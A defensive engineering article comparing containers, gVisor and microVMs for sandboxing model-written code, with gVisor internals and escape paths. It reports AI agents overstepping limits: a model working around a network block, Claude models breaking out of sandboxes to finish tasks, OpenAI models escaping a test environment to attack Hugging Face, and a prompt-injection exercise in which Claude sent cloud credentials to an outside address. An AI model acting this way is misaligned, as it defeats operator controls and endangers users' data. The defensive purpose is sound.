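# Choosing gVisor or microVM isolation for model-written code, and weighing its cost against a sandbox escape

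## Why model-written code is isolated, and the rule of thumb

Many products run code written by language models before anyone has read it. Their operators usually put the code in a sandbox, which limits the files, machines and networks it can reach. Sandboxes differ in strength. An ordinary Linux container is the lightest common kind. gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, puts a second layer of operating-system software between the code and the machine. A microVM is a virtual machine cut down to start fast and use little memory. Stronger sandboxes tend to be slower, use more memory or take more engineering time, so operators have to decide how much isolation each workload needs.

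Suppose a customer uploads a spreadsheet to an online assistant and asks for a chart. The model writes a Python script, installs a package from a public repository to read the file format, and runs both on a rented server that also serves other customers. Nobody at the company has read the script, and quite possibly nobody has read the package. Cloudflare, a network company that hosts sandboxes for this kind of work, classes code from models, users and dependencies as untrusted.

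### How the code can do harm

The script may simply be wrong. It may delete a folder it should have read, or load the file so inefficiently that it uses all the server's memory and slows other workloads. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) lists this among the dangers of AI agents (models that choose and carry out actions with software tools) as "benign failure", meaning damage caused by a model error or a feedback loop, without an attacker. Some products check for the most obvious cases. In its default mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, requires the user's approval for any command it recognises as removing the working directory. According to Anthropic's documentation, this check is a permission gate, not a sandbox.

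Someone may also have planted instructions in the material the model reads, an attack security researchers call prompt injection. A hidden cell in the spreadsheet, or a line in the package's description, could contain an instruction to collect every password the assistant can find and send them to an outside address. The customer who uploaded the file may not know the instruction is there. The attack works because the model receives the request and the file together as text, and models do not reliably distinguish instructions from data. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* names this indirect form of injection as the primary threat to coding agents, and lists poisoned code repositories, pull requests and configuration files among its sources.

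NVIDIA's red team, the staff who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses, sees problems with having either a person or a program approve each action. People who must approve dozens of actions get into the habit of clicking yes. A program that inspects the agent's commands can detect a command starting, but not what other processes do once that command launches them, so an attacker can reach a forbidden tool through a permitted one. Operating system controls cover every process however it started, which is why the discussion turns so quickly from the model to the machine that runs its code.

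The model itself may exceed its permissions while trying to finish the job. Suppose a network block stops the package from downloading, and the model looks for a way around the block so that it can still produce the chart. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, classifies this as "misaligned and deceptive behaviours". The entry covers agents that take harmful or disallowed actions to fulfil an objective without any malicious input. OWASP distinguishes this behaviour from hallucination because it comes from the model's reasoning rather than random error.

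Script bugs, planted instructions and models that work around obstacles all reach the server as requests from a running process, but they place different demands on the sandbox. A plain container with a memory limit will confine the damage from most accidents, such as a script deleting the wrong folder. Breaking out of the container takes a deliberate search for a flaw, so the case for gVisor or a microVM rests mainly on planted instructions and on models that work around obstacles, and much less on script bugs. Podala Narasimha cautiously assumes that once an injection succeeds, the attacker controls every later choice the agent makes. His paper reports no measured attack rates, so this is a design assumption, not an estimate of how often it happens.

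### What a container shares with the machine

Whether an ordinary container can hold a determined attacker depends on the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls memory, files, devices and processes. A program has to ask the kernel to open a file, and this request is a system call. When the script reads the spreadsheet, the kernel checks whether the script has permission to open the file and, if so, opens it. The host is the server where the script runs, including the server's own operating system.

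A container is a group of processes to which the host's kernel gives a restricted view of the machine. Docker, the best-known container tool, builds one out of these kernel features:

- Namespaces limit what a process sees. The script gets its own list of processes, its own network interfaces and its own tree of files, and the other customers' folders do not appear in it.
- Cgroups, short for control groups, limit what it uses, for instance one processor and half a gigabyte of memory.
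- Seccomp limits which system calls it may make. A filter at the entrance to the kernel rejects the calls that the operator has ruled out. By the count in *Agent Runtime Isolation*, a practitioner guide from 2026, Docker's default filter blocks 44 calls and leaves about 300 open.

The kernel enforces namespaces, cgroups and seccomp, and every container on the server shares that kernel, so a single kernel bug can defeat all three. Suppose the code behind a permitted system call has a bug. Seccomp lets an attacker's script make the call because it is allowed, and the script's arguments then trigger the bug inside the kernel. If the bug lets the attacker write to kernel memory, they can change the kernel's records of each process's privileges, then escape the namespaces and remove the cgroup limits.

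Many kernel bugs are in drivers or system calls that a container cannot reach, and a tighter filter blocks access to more of them, so the guide overstates the risk a little when it claims that any kernel vulnerability can be triggered from inside a container. But one reachable bug is enough, as Podala Narasimha notes. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* documentation adds that code can also escape through the container runtime, the program that sets containers up. The runtime often runs as a privileged user with access to most system calls, so a flaw in it can also give an attacker access to the host.

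Security engineers call it an escape when code in a sandbox gains access to the host, to another customer's data or to a network that the operator meant to keep it off. On the spreadsheet company's server, an escape through the kernel would expose every other customer's files on that machine. Cloudfleet's *Kata Containers* page mentions that an escape can also expose the credentials that other workloads on the machine hold, which may give access to systems beyond it.

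Could the operator just tighten seccomp until almost nothing gets through? For a known program this works fairly well. An engineer records which calls a web server makes during testing and forbids the rest. Nobody can do that for code that does not exist yet. The assistant may parse a table this morning and compile a C library in the afternoon, and the filter has to allow for both. *Agent Runtime Isolation* gives this unpredictability as its reason for asking for more than a filter. Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* page makes a similar point about shared clusters in general: it is hard to find one set of such rules that suits every workload. (Kubernetes is the open-source system that many companies use to run containers across groups of machines.)

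A virtual machine runs its own kernel, called the guest kernel, instead of sharing the host's. Host software called a hypervisor isolates the machine using special processor features. An attacker who exploits a bug in the guest kernel controls the guest but still has to break the hypervisor to reach the host. Google Cloud describes the hypervisor as a "relatively strong security boundary", and the qualifier is sensible because hypervisors have bugs too. gVisor instead answers the program's system calls in a separate kernel that runs as an ordinary process on the host. With either approach, a bug in the kernel that handles the script's system calls no longer gives an attacker direct control of the host.

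The other customers in the example are tenants. A tenant is a customer or user whose code and data the operator must protect from the others on the same hardware. Kubernetes' documentation notes that the term has no single definition, since a tenant may be a team inside one company or an outside customer of a software vendor. Engineers call multi-tenancy "hard" when the tenants do not trust each other and "soft" when weaker separation is enough. Two teams in one company that share a server are tenants in the soft sense, and a rule written for strangers may be stricter than they need.

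### The rule, and who else gives it

According to the one-line summary in *Agent Runtime Isolation*, code from a language model needs "at minimum gVisor", a service with several tenants needs Firecracker or Kata Containers, and a hardened Docker container is enough for an agent that only produces text. Firecracker is Amazon's program for running microVMs. Kata Containers is an open-source project that runs containers inside lightweight virtual machines but keeps the usual container interface, so it works with Kubernetes. Some rows in the guide's longer table change how the summary should be read.

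| What the agent does | What the guide asks for |
|---|---|
| Produces text, uses no tools | Docker with seccomp |
| Runs internal scripts that people wrote and know | Docker with a tighter filter and all special privileges dropped |
| Runs model-written code | gVisor as the minimum, Firecracker as the recommendation |
| Runs code for several tenants | Firecracker or Kata Containers |
| Handles financial, health or personal data | Firecracker, a list of permitted network destinations, and secrets supplied separately |
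| Needs a graphics processor | gVisor or Kata Containers |

According to the guide, then, gVisor is the minimum, and Firecracker is preferable even for a single tenant. The exemption for text-only agents is also narrower than the one-line version suggests, because it covers only agents without tools. Velida, in *Preventing Unexpected Code Execution in AI Agents*, describes a chat assistant for personal health data that cannot run code but has twelve tools that fetch records. The model fills in the tools' parameters, and Velida treats each one as untrusted input and checks it before use.

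This is engineering advice that follows from the shared-kernel argument, and the guide does not derive it from measured escape rates. No authoritative body has endorsed the exact wording, so it helps to compare it with what better-known documents recommend.

Parts of the Kubernetes documentation come close to this rule. The multi-tenancy page says engineers often recommend sandboxing for untrusted code, and it lists virtual machines and userspace kernels (gVisor's type) as the two popular approaches without ranking them. The *Security* pages state that the project does not recommend a specific container runtime. The documentation for Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project for workloads such as model-written code, is more specific. It describes Kata Containers as the strongest boundary, ideal for several tenants or for highly untrusted code, and suggests gVisor for users who want isolation without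 hardware virtualization. This nearly matches the second half of the rule, though "ideal for" is much weaker than "needs".

OWASP's advice is less strict than the rule. In its list of threats to AI agents, OWASP advises operators to sandbox the execution of generated code, without naming a technology. In a later guideline, which Velida quotes, it asks for "sandboxed containers with strict limits including network access". A team could meet that wording with an ordinary container and a few restrictions and still fall short of the rule. Velida follows the guideline with a Docker container that runs without administrator rights. That is reasonable for an agent that runs no code, but it would probably be too little for the spreadsheet assistant, given the shared-kernel argument.

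NVIDIA's red team is stricter about gVisor. It recommends running agents in a fully virtualized environment and treats gVisor as an intermediate measure, better than a shared kernel but with "potentially weaker" guarantees than full virtualization. This advice is for coding agents on developers' own machines, where there may be no other tenant. Virtualization is still only a recommended control. The mandatory controls are limits on network traffic leaving the sandbox and bans on writing files outside the agent's working folder and on changing the agent's configuration files.

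Hosting companies tend to state the rule in a way that suits their products. *How to run AI-generated code safely*, from Northflank, which sells microVM sandboxes, assigns gVisor to moderate risks and calls microVMs the standard approach for user-facing or multi-tenant products. Google has less reason to prefer either, since Google Cloud's *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox* now lists both a gVisor type and a microVM type. Apart from OWASP's looser wording, these sources agree that untrusted code should not use the host's kernel directly. They disagree about whether gVisor is enough, and the argument so far doesn't settle this because it only shows what is wrong with containers.

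### Where the rule came from

gVisor and microVMs predate the problem of isolating model-written code. Kata Containers dates from 2017, when two earlier projects for running containers in virtual machines merged. Google released gVisor in May 2018 after some years of internal use. According to the technical notes at system-knowledge.pages.dev, Google had run its own software in containers since the early 2000s, but the shared kernel became unacceptable once outside customers began running code on the same infrastructure. Amazon released Firecracker later in 2018 for Lambda, a service that runs short programs for thousands of customers at a time. According to *Agent Runtime Isolation*, containers did not separate those customers well enough, and QEMU, the established program for running virtual machines, was too heavy at 1.4 million lines of code.

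In each case, a customer wrote the untrusted code. The rule treats a language model like that customer. Cloudfleet's reasoning is that models write and execute code nobody has reviewed, so the code is untrusted by definition. The comparison holds for the host, because a kernel exploit works the same way whoever wrote it. The boundary that protected Lambda's customers from one another will also protect the spreadsheet company's customers from one another.

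It holds less well for the customer whose request started the script. Someone who uploads a function to Lambda has chosen that code, but the spreadsheet customer did not choose the script, which can read their file and may have a password to their database. Cloudflare warns that isolation does not limit what code does inside its own sandbox, and that operators should assume the code will use every file, credential and network connection it can reach. If a planted instruction makes the script send the spreadsheet to a stranger, and the network is open, a microVM does no more than a container to stop it.

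## Judging the workload before choosing a boundary

A stronger boundary matters most when an escape would reach something valuable, so an engineer should find out what surrounds the code before comparing gVisor with a microVM. Six questions cover most of what the engineer needs to find out, and answering an early one sometimes makes later questions unnecessary.

### The questions, in order

The first question is whether the agent runs code at all. If it only returns text, a hardened container is enough. But some agents run code that nobody listed as a tool. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three such flaws in Claude Code, which outsiders reported between mid-2025 and January 2026. In the simplest one, a developer downloaded a repository to review a change. Its settings file contained a hook, which is a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a set moment.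 Claude Code ran the hook at startup, before asking the developer whether to trust the folder. Before calling an agent text-only, an engineer has to check its settings files and plugins as well as its tools.

If the agent runs code, the user can influence that code, and so can anyone who writes a file, web page or package that the agent reads. Even a trusted user can be tricked into passing on an attacker's instructions. In an exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like ordinary task instructions, and the employee ran it in Claude Code. One step told Claude to read the cloud credentials on the machine and send them to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic's filters had nothing unusual to detect because the instruction came from the legitimate user. A container with a tight filter can be enough for code that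 only known staff influence and that reads nothing from outside. Once an outsider can influence the code, the shared-kernel argument applies and gVisor becomes the starting point.

The engineer should then list what the code can reach without escaping and, separately, what more it could reach by escaping. A stronger boundary protects only the items on the second list, so the engineer should shorten the first by removing access. Cloud Run, Google's service for running customers' containers, now offers sandboxes for model-written code. SecurityBrief UK reports that these cannot read the parent service's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords, and that they block outbound traffic by default. The most dangerous tasks combine private data, untrusted text and a network connection. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) suggests splitting such a task into stages, so that the stage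 that reads the untrusted text has no network access and the stage with network access never receives that text.

Permitted destinations belong on the first list too. In July 2026, OpenAI models left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to The Stack, they got out through a flaw in an internal package server that OpenAI had deliberately let them reach, and neither gVisor nor a microVM would have blocked that route. The two differ on the second list. Production passwords or other customers' files on the host are reasons to use a microVM, while an empty machine that the operator deletes after each job gives an escaped script little to take.

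The engineer should ask whether customers share a host and whether they also share a kernel. Two customers in ordinary containers on the same host share its kernel. In gVisor sandboxes, each customer has a separate gVisor kernel, but both sandboxes run on the same host kernel. In microVMs, the customers share only the hardware and the host software that runs the virtual machines. If each customer has a separate rented machine, an escape exposes mainly that customer's own data, and gVisor may be enough.

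A model that is good at finding flaws is a reason to favour a microVM, but a weak one is not a reason to use anything weaker than gVisor. Anthropic has seen Claude models break out of a sandbox to finish a task, and it warns that more capable models make fewer mistakes but find more unexpected routes around restrictions. In *From fork() to Fleet*, Bhardwaj (2026), who works on agent infrastructure at OpenAI, gives models' growing skill at finding and chaining bugs as a reason to want more than gVisor. Even if the model is weak, an attacker can write the exploit and use a planted instruction to have the model run it.

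Practical needs can rule out the boundary that the other answers favour. Firecracker is a poor fit for work on a graphics processor (GPU). Other microVM software can give a guest access to a GPU, but according to Bhardwaj's talk, passing through a whole device ties it to one sandbox unless the hardware and driver can split it. MicroVMs also need the processor's virtualization features, which a rented virtual machine may not offer. Northflank uses gVisor for GPU work where those features are unavailable, according to the gVisor project's list of users.

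gVisor's own weakness is compatibility. gVisor's *Applications* page warns that some features will always be missing and that the only real way to know whether a program works is to try it. Engineers at Tencent, the Chinese internet company, tried it on a large scale. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, report more than 74,000 side-by-side comparisons with ordinary containers. The gVisor blog's summary puts the compatibility problems they found and resolved at about 1.7% of test cases. Since September 2026 gVisor has also been able to run systemd, the program that manages services on many full Linux systems. For an agent that must run containers inside its sandbox, a microVM is still the safer bet. Google Cloud's *Select an execution environment for services* lists full support for system calls, namespaces and cgroups as a feature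 of Cloud Run's microVM environment, and Docker depends on all of these.

### A coding agent on a laptop

A developer might have an agent edit a repository, install packages and run tests on her laptop. Strangers can influence the code through the packages. Her source code, cloud passwords and login keys for other machines are on the same disk, and the laptop has no other tenants. A script that can read her home folder and use the network can already get most of what an attacker would want. A kernel exploit adds little, so the most important boundary is the one between the agent and her own files.

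Coding agents differ widely in how they isolate the code they run. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of eleven agents in *Harness Engineering*. Mini-SWE-Agent, about 100 lines of Python that give the model a command shell, has only a spending limit and a step limit for safety, so any isolation has to come from wherever the user runs it. OpenAI's Codex combines policy rules, a model that reviews approvals, and an operating-system sandbox on three platforms. Mini-SWE-Agent's makers report benchmark scores in the same range as those of far larger systems. The scores come from different models and dates, but they suggest that a developer comparing them would not notice a missing sandbox.

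Claude Code at first asked permission for each risky action. Users approved about 93% of the requests, a measure of the habit of clicking yes that NVIDIA's red team described. Anthropic then added a sandbox based on the operating system's controls. It lets the agent read files, restricts writing to the project folder and denies network access by default. Permission requests fell by 84%.

The agent in that sandbox still uses the laptop's kernel, so the sandbox doesn't meet the rule's minimum. Docker's *AI Engineer World's Fair 2026* (2026) argues for a hardware boundary on the laptop once an agent can install packages, run Docker and reach the network. Docker sells microVM sandboxes, but the argument is reasonable for an agent with that much freedom.

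Wang and Zheng make the opposite complaint, that containers, gVisor and microVMs all suit this job poorly. An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, and setting up a container or microVM can take longer than running a 50-millisecond Python script. Some of these tools also need administrator rights or virtualization support that the developer may not have. Wang and Zheng propose Sandlock, a tool published by Wang's company that relies on access controls already in Linux. By their measurement, it adds only a few milliseconds per command.

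An operator can avoid much of the startup overhead by opening one sandbox for a whole session and running every command inside it. A hijacked command can then tamper with the files that the next command uses, but this matters less when one person owns everything in the session. Wang and Zheng also exclude kernel flaws from the attacks that Sandlock should stop, and they call a microVM "the right answer" for hostile code from several tenants. Their objection is a good reason not to apply the rule to every short command on a single user's machine, but it doesn't change the advice for shared servers.

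If the developer watches the agent work, she can reasonably make a deliberate exception to the rule and use an operating-system sandbox, provided that it blocks the network by default and hides the folders that hold her credentials. If she leaves the agent running unattended, or it needs Docker, she should put it in a microVM. Her employer may object to this, because Anthropic found that a virtual machine also hides the agent from the security software that companies install on staff laptops. Anthropic could offer only event logs after the fact instead of live monitoring.

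### An internal data-analysis tool

Suppose a company lets its staff ask questions about sales data in plain English. A model answers by writing Python, which runs on the company's Kubernetes cluster beside other internal services. The staff mean no harm, but the data includes customers' support messages, any of which could contain a planted instruction. The other teams on the cluster belong to the same company, so this is only soft multi-tenancy. An escape would mainly expose the credentials of neighbouring services.

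gVisor is a good choice here. In Kubernetes, an engineer selects it through a setting called the runtime class and can select Kata Containers the same way, so changing the decision later is cheap. The usual method of connecting directly to a running job does not work with either, and traffic has to go through a separate router. Companies that already use Ray, a system for spreading computing work across a cluster, can create gVisor sandboxes from inside it, as Anyscale's *Announcing Native Sandboxing in Ray* explains.

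Sensitive sales records alone do not justify a microVM. The script has to read them to do its job and, as with the spreadsheet, a stronger boundary would not stop it from sending them to a stranger. Read-only database access and a short list of permitted network destinations would protect the records better. Kata becomes worthwhile if the same machines also run payroll, or if the company later opens the tool to its clients.

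### A public service for thousands of customers

A public service is the riskiest case by nearly every measure. Anyone can sign up, and a hostile customer can paste in an exploit without having to trick the model. Unrelated customers share hosts, so one escape may expose many of them. The service should give each customer a separate microVM, keep long-lived credentials out of it, and block outbound traffic except to the destinations the task needs.

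If the service rents machines without virtualization support, it can run gVisor and assign each machine to one customer. Customers then never share a host kernel, but many of the machines will sit partly idle.

### What operators run

The operators' choices only partly match these decisions, and the evidence is patchy. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, complains that sandboxing products rarely have thorough documentation. Anthropic's account and Google Cloud's *Security design overview* are among the more detailed sources.

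| Operator and product | Whose code it runs | Boundary | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, claude.ai | Many customers', on Anthropic's servers | gVisor on isolated infrastructure | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Claude Code | One developer's, on their own machine | Operating-system sandbox | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Claude Cowork | One office worker's, on their own machine | Virtual machine | Anthropic |
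| Google, Cloud Run | Many customers' | gVisor or a microVM, each with a hardware-backed layer | Google Cloud |
| Tencent, agent training | Its own | gVisor | Tan and colleagues |
| Modal and Snowflake | Many customers' | gVisor | gVisor project |
| OpenAI | "Some higher-risk tasks" | gVisor | gVisor project |

Anthropic does almost the reverse of what the rule recommends. It runs strangers' code in gVisor on its servers but gives a single Cowork user a full virtual machine. Its reason is that Cowork is for office workers, who cannot be expected to judge whether a shell command is safe, so the boundary must hold without their approval. Only the folders that the user and the product share with the virtual machine are visible inside it, and credentials stay outside. Anthropic later moved the program that directs the agent out of the virtual machine, because the whole product was unusable when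 the virtual machine failed to start, but model-written code still runs inside. The rule leaves out the user's ability to supervise, which is sensible to consider on a personal machine.

OpenAI's practice is harder to establish. The Stack, reporting on Bhardwaj's talk, says the company uses microVMs, while the gVisor project lists OpenAI as a user. Both may be true, since OpenAI has many products. The conference's write-up of the talk presents a recommended design and does not list what each OpenAI product runs on.

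The entries for Modal, which rents out computing power, and Snowflake, a data platform, come from the same project list, to which companies can add themselves. The list quotes Modal's security page but cites no company page for Snowflake. Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day, which is good evidence that gVisor works at scale. This use provides little evidence about how well gVisor keeps customers apart, because the sandboxes serve Tencent's own training.

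### Whether gVisor is enough for several tenants

Bhardwaj makes the fullest case against relying on gVisor. An attacker inside it must first take over gVisor's kernel or its file-handling process, then find a second flaw that gives access to the host kernel through a restricted interface. He accepts that this makes an attack harder, but he worries that models are getting better at chaining such flaws, and a successful chain reaches the host kernel that every tenant shares. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel in a microVM does not yet control the host.

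Bhardwaj concedes that microVMs can fail too, through flaws in their emulated devices or in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. Switching between guest and host also takes time, and the host needs the guest's cooperation to reclaim unused memory. He would accept these drawbacks because engineers can often fix slowness, while a company that leaks its customers' data may never regain their trust. In his experience, teams often start with containers or gVisor and then discover that their agents need a complete Linux machine, so he advises founders to begin with microVMs. He worked at Google on crosvm, the program from which Firecracker began.

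gVisor's defenders can point to years of use with strangers' code. Google built it into App Engine, Cloud Run and Cloud Functions, three services that run customers' programs, as Google Cloud's *gVisor* article describes. The company also says that gVisor's code is small, that it reviews every change for security, and that its engineers write most changes in a way that avoids memory errors, a common source of exploits. Anthropic reports that gVisor, seccomp and its hypervisors have all been dependable, and that the piece that failed was a proxy it had written itself to filter outgoing traffic. On that evidence, a team that spends months replacing gVisor with microVMs may be strengthening the part least likely to break.

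This record supports gVisor on its own less than it first appears to. Both Cloud Run environments include a hardware-backed layer that Google describes as equivalent to individual virtual machines, so Cloud Run's safety record reflects both gVisor and virtualization. In its account, Anthropic does not explain how it distributes claude.ai customers across its isolated infrastructure, and "dependable" is its own judgement, based on the failures it knows about. Modal and Snowflake may use gVisor alone to separate strangers, but their short entries do not describe what gVisor runs on.

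An operator can run gVisor inside a virtual machine, so the disagreement is about whether gVisor alone is enough when strangers share a kernel. Bhardwaj has the better argument here, though it is based on how the layers fit together, not on measured escape rates. Strangers need a hardware boundary between them, whether or not their code also runs in gVisor. An operator that already uses gVisor can add that boundary by giving each customer's sandboxes a separate virtual machine, without changing the sandboxes.

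## How gVisor separates code from the host kernel

Giving each customer a separate virtual machine costs money, so an operator needs to know how much protection gVisor provides without one. That depends on what a script can still reach on the host. The simplest way to see this is to follow the spreadsheet assistant's script as it reads the uploaded file and then uses the network.

A layer called the platform catches the script's system calls and passes them to the Sentry, which is gVisor's own kernel. Google's engineers wrote the Sentry from scratch in Go, and it has its own versions of Linux's file handling, memory management and networking. A helper process called the Gofer runs outside the sandbox and gives the Sentry access to the files the operator has shared.

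### Reading one file

Suppose the spreadsheet is in a folder on the host that the operator has shared with the sandbox. With gVisor's default settings, reading it takes these steps:

1. Python makes a system call to open the file. The host kernel checks the call against a filter that gVisor installed, refuses to carry it out and sends the script's process a signal.
2. The signal starts a small piece of gVisor code inside that process. This code writes the details of the call into memory that the process shares with the Sentry.
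3. The Sentry finds the file in its own record of the sandbox's folders and checks whether the script may open it.
4. The Sentry opens the real file on the host. At startup, the Gofer gave it a file descriptor for the shared folder, which is a number that a process uses to refer to something it has open. The Sentry asks the host kernel for the spreadsheet relative to that folder.
5. Python makes another system call to read the contents, and gVisor catches that one too. The Sentry makes its own read call to the host kernel, passes the data to the script and lets it continue.

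The host kernel still reads the file, but the system call comes from the Sentry. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, a program in the sandbox can't choose the exact arguments of a host system call. Many kernel exploits depend on unusual arguments, so this removes much of what an attacker would normally use. The Sentry handles some calls without the host. For example, if the script requests its process ID, the Sentry returns it from its own table.

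In step 4, the Sentry opens files directly through a feature called directfs. Originally it had to send each request to the Gofer, which opened the file for it, and the round trips were slow. Directfs, which became the default in 2023, required a looser filter on the Sentry and some extra privileges, including one that overrides ordinary file permissions (gVisor, 2023). The Sentry still can't follow symbolic links (files that point to other files) or leave the shared folder to reach the rest of the host, but the protection now relies less on the filter and more on Linux's own separation of file systems.

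An operator can restore the stricter arrangement by setting `--directfs=false`, with some loss of speed. This seems a reasonable trade for a service that runs strangers' code and does little file work.

By default, gVisor stores changes to the sandbox's root file system in a separate layer and leaves the original files unchanged. gVisor's *Filesystem* page shows that this default covers only the root file system, so a script that deletes a spreadsheet from a writable shared folder deletes the operator's copy. The setting `--overlay2=all:memory` extends the protection to shared folders, but the changes then take up memory and disappear with the sandbox.

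### Sending one packet

Now suppose the script tries to upload the chart. The platform passes the script's request for a network connection to the Sentry, as before. The Sentry contains a complete set of networking code, called netstack, which tracks the connection and assembles each packet.

The Sentry can't open network sockets on the host. According to gVisor's *Networking Guide*, it starts with a single socket for sending and receiving raw packets, and all outside traffic goes through that socket. The Sentry writes finished packets to a virtual network device that Docker or Kubernetes set up for the container, and the host forwards them like packets from any other container. Traffic between two programs in the same sandbox never leaves the Sentry.

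A bug in the host's code for managing connections is therefore much harder for the script to reach. But netstack doesn't limit where packets go, so the operator has to restrict egress (network traffic leaving the sandbox) with firewall rules outside gVisor, or turn off outside traffic with `--network=none`. gVisor's *Networking* page also describes an experimental option that sends packets to an external proxy, where the operator can filter them. This option covers only the main network interface, so traffic on any other interface would bypass the proxy.

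### Systrap and KVM

gVisor has two supported ways of catching system calls. The signal in the file example belongs to Systrap, the default. Systrap needs no virtualization features, so it works on nearly any Linux machine, including a rented virtual machine.

Signals are slow, and Systrap avoids many of them by rewriting the program as it runs. Bogomolov (2023) explains in *Releasing Systrap* that programs on x86 processors usually make a system call with a pair of instructions that take up seven bytes, just enough room for a jump instruction. When gVisor detects this pattern, it can replace the pair with a jump to its own code, so later calls from that spot skip the filter and the signal.

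gVisor can instead use KVM, with the Sentry acting as both the guest's operating system and the program that manages the virtual machine. Unlike a microVM, this setup has no Linux kernel inside and emulates no hardware devices. It uses the processor's virtualization features mainly to catch system calls quickly and keep memory separate.

KVM is the faster platform on bare metal (a physical machine with no hypervisor underneath), but it needs access to the host's `/dev/kvm`. On a rented virtual machine it also needs nested virtualization, where one virtual machine runs inside another, and many cloud machines don't offer that. gVisor's *Changing Platforms* page advises against nested virtualization in production because it is slow and has caused security problems. This leaves Systrap for most companies that rent their servers. Older guides mention another platform, ptrace, which the project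 no longer supports.

### What the host kernel still handles

The Sentry is an ordinary process that needs the host kernel for files, packets, memory and time, so gVisor doesn't hide the host kernel completely, though people sometimes describe it that way. gVisor's developers say it never passes a system call through to the host. That is accurate for ordinary calls, but a call from the script can still cause the Sentry to make one or more host calls of its own.

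With the strictest settings, a seccomp filter limits the Sentry to little more than reading and writing what it already has open, copying and closing file descriptors, setting timers, handling signals, and making threads wait for each other. *Optimizing seccomp usage in gVisor* (Perot, 2024) reports that the most common host call by far is futex, which makes threads wait and wakes them up.

gVisor now builds the filter each time it starts, so the number of system calls it allows depends on the options the operator has chosen. A startup log from an early version, shown in *Gvisor inside* (2018), lists 55 allowed calls, none for opening files or sockets.

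| Option | Default | What it adds to the host's exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Directfs | On | The Sentry may open and change files in shared folders |
| Host networking | Off | The Sentry may create host sockets, and the host's own networking code handles the script's connections |
| KVM platform | Off | gVisor relies on the host's KVM code to catch calls |
| GPU access | Off | The Sentry may forward requests to the graphics driver in the host kernel |

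The first row slightly corrects gVisor's documentation. The *Security Model* rules out opening new files on the host in one passage and makes an exception for directfs in another. Directfs is on by default, so the exception applies to most installations.

The script can also interact with the host kernel without relying on system calls. Its instructions run directly on the processor, and some make the kernel respond, such as when the program reads memory that isn't ready yet. Attackers have found flaws in this kind of response. gVisor's documentation cites a bug called POPSS, which required only the ability to run native code, not any particular system call or file. gVisor relies on the host and the hardware to defend against such bugs and against side channels, in which a program infers another program's secrets from the processor's timing or shared caches.

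### What an attacker has to break

If an attacker plants an exploit in the script to get other customers' files, the usual route with Systrap and no GPU has the two stages Bhardwaj described.

The attacker must first find a flaw in the Sentry, trigger it through a system call, and use it to run their own instructions inside the Sentry's process. Crashing the Sentry would only stop the attacker's own sandbox. An attacker running code in the Sentry's process would control everything the Sentry has open, including the shared files and the packet socket, and could make host system calls with arguments of their choice.

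An attacker who takes over the Sentry would still be inside another sandbox. The Sentry runs with few privileges and an empty root directory, and its filter rejects many host system calls, including those that start a new program. To get out, the attacker needs a flaw in the host kernel that the permitted calls can reach. A flaw in the Gofer might also help, because the Gofer runs with slightly more privileges.

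According to the gVisor project's introduction for security researchers, an attacker has to exploit both the Sentry and the host kernel, which share no code. A published Linux exploit therefore shouldn't work against both. This is the best argument for gVisor over a container with a tight filter, where one reachable kernel flaw is enough. But one flaw is sometimes enough to get past gVisor too. A processor flaw like POPSS can reach the host directly, and so can a flaw that makes the container software start the script without gVisor.

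Go makes the first stage harder because it is memory-safe, which means it normally stops a program from writing past the end of a block of memory or using memory it has already released. Linux is written mostly in C, which allows both mistakes, and attackers often use them to take over a kernel. The Sentry's developers keep code that bypasses Go's checks in separately named files, where reviewers can find it, and they don't allow C code in the Sentry.

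Go doesn't prevent logic errors in the Sentry. If a developer gets a permission check wrong, or handles two simultaneous requests in the wrong order, the Sentry may be memory-safe and still open a file it should refuse to open. The developers continuously test the Sentry with random input to look for such errors. Go also doesn't protect the host kernel underneath, which is unchanged C code.

gVisor also has no effect on what happens between programs in the same sandbox. They share a Sentry and can usually reach the same files, so the spreadsheet company needs a separate sandbox for each customer, not one large sandbox for all of them.

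### How GPU access widens the exposure

Programs use a GPU by sending requests to its driver, which runs in the host kernel. gVisor can't replace NVIDIA's driver with its own, so it uses a component called nvproxy, which looks like an ordinary NVIDIA device to the script. nvproxy translates the memory addresses and file descriptors in the script's requests and forwards the types of request it supports to the real driver.

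With nvproxy, an attacker may not need a flaw in the Sentry first, because a harmful request that nvproxy accepts could trigger a bug in the host's driver directly. The filter on the Sentry also has to be looser to let nvproxy's requests through.

gVisor's developers were open about the limits when they designed this. gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023) lists extra isolation between GPU workloads as a non-goal, beyond what the driver and hardware already provide. Two customers who share a graphics card therefore depend on NVIDIA's separation between them. A company that runs strangers' GPU code would be safer renting a separate machine for each customer than relying on gVisor to keep them apart.

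According to its *GPU Support* page, gVisor supports most programs that use CUDA, NVIDIA's system for general computing on its cards, but only with selected driver versions. The command `runsc nvproxy list-supported-drivers` prints them. An engineer should check this list before updating the host's driver, since an urgent security update may arrive before gVisor supports it.

### Which programs fail, and how

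The Sentry replaces Linux's system calls, so a program can use only the features that gVisor's developers have written. One edition of gVisor's table for x86 processors lists 274 of 350 system calls as working at least partly. For ARM processors, gVisor lists 250 of 294.

These totals overstate the gap. Some of the missing calls are obsolete, and Linux itself never implemented a few of them. Others restart the machine or load new code into the kernel, which a sandboxed script should not do. The gaps that users may notice include performance counters, some message queues, and the tracing features that advanced monitoring tools need. Before each release, the developers run the standard tests for Python, Java, Node.js, PHP and Go, so the spreadsheet script will very probably work.

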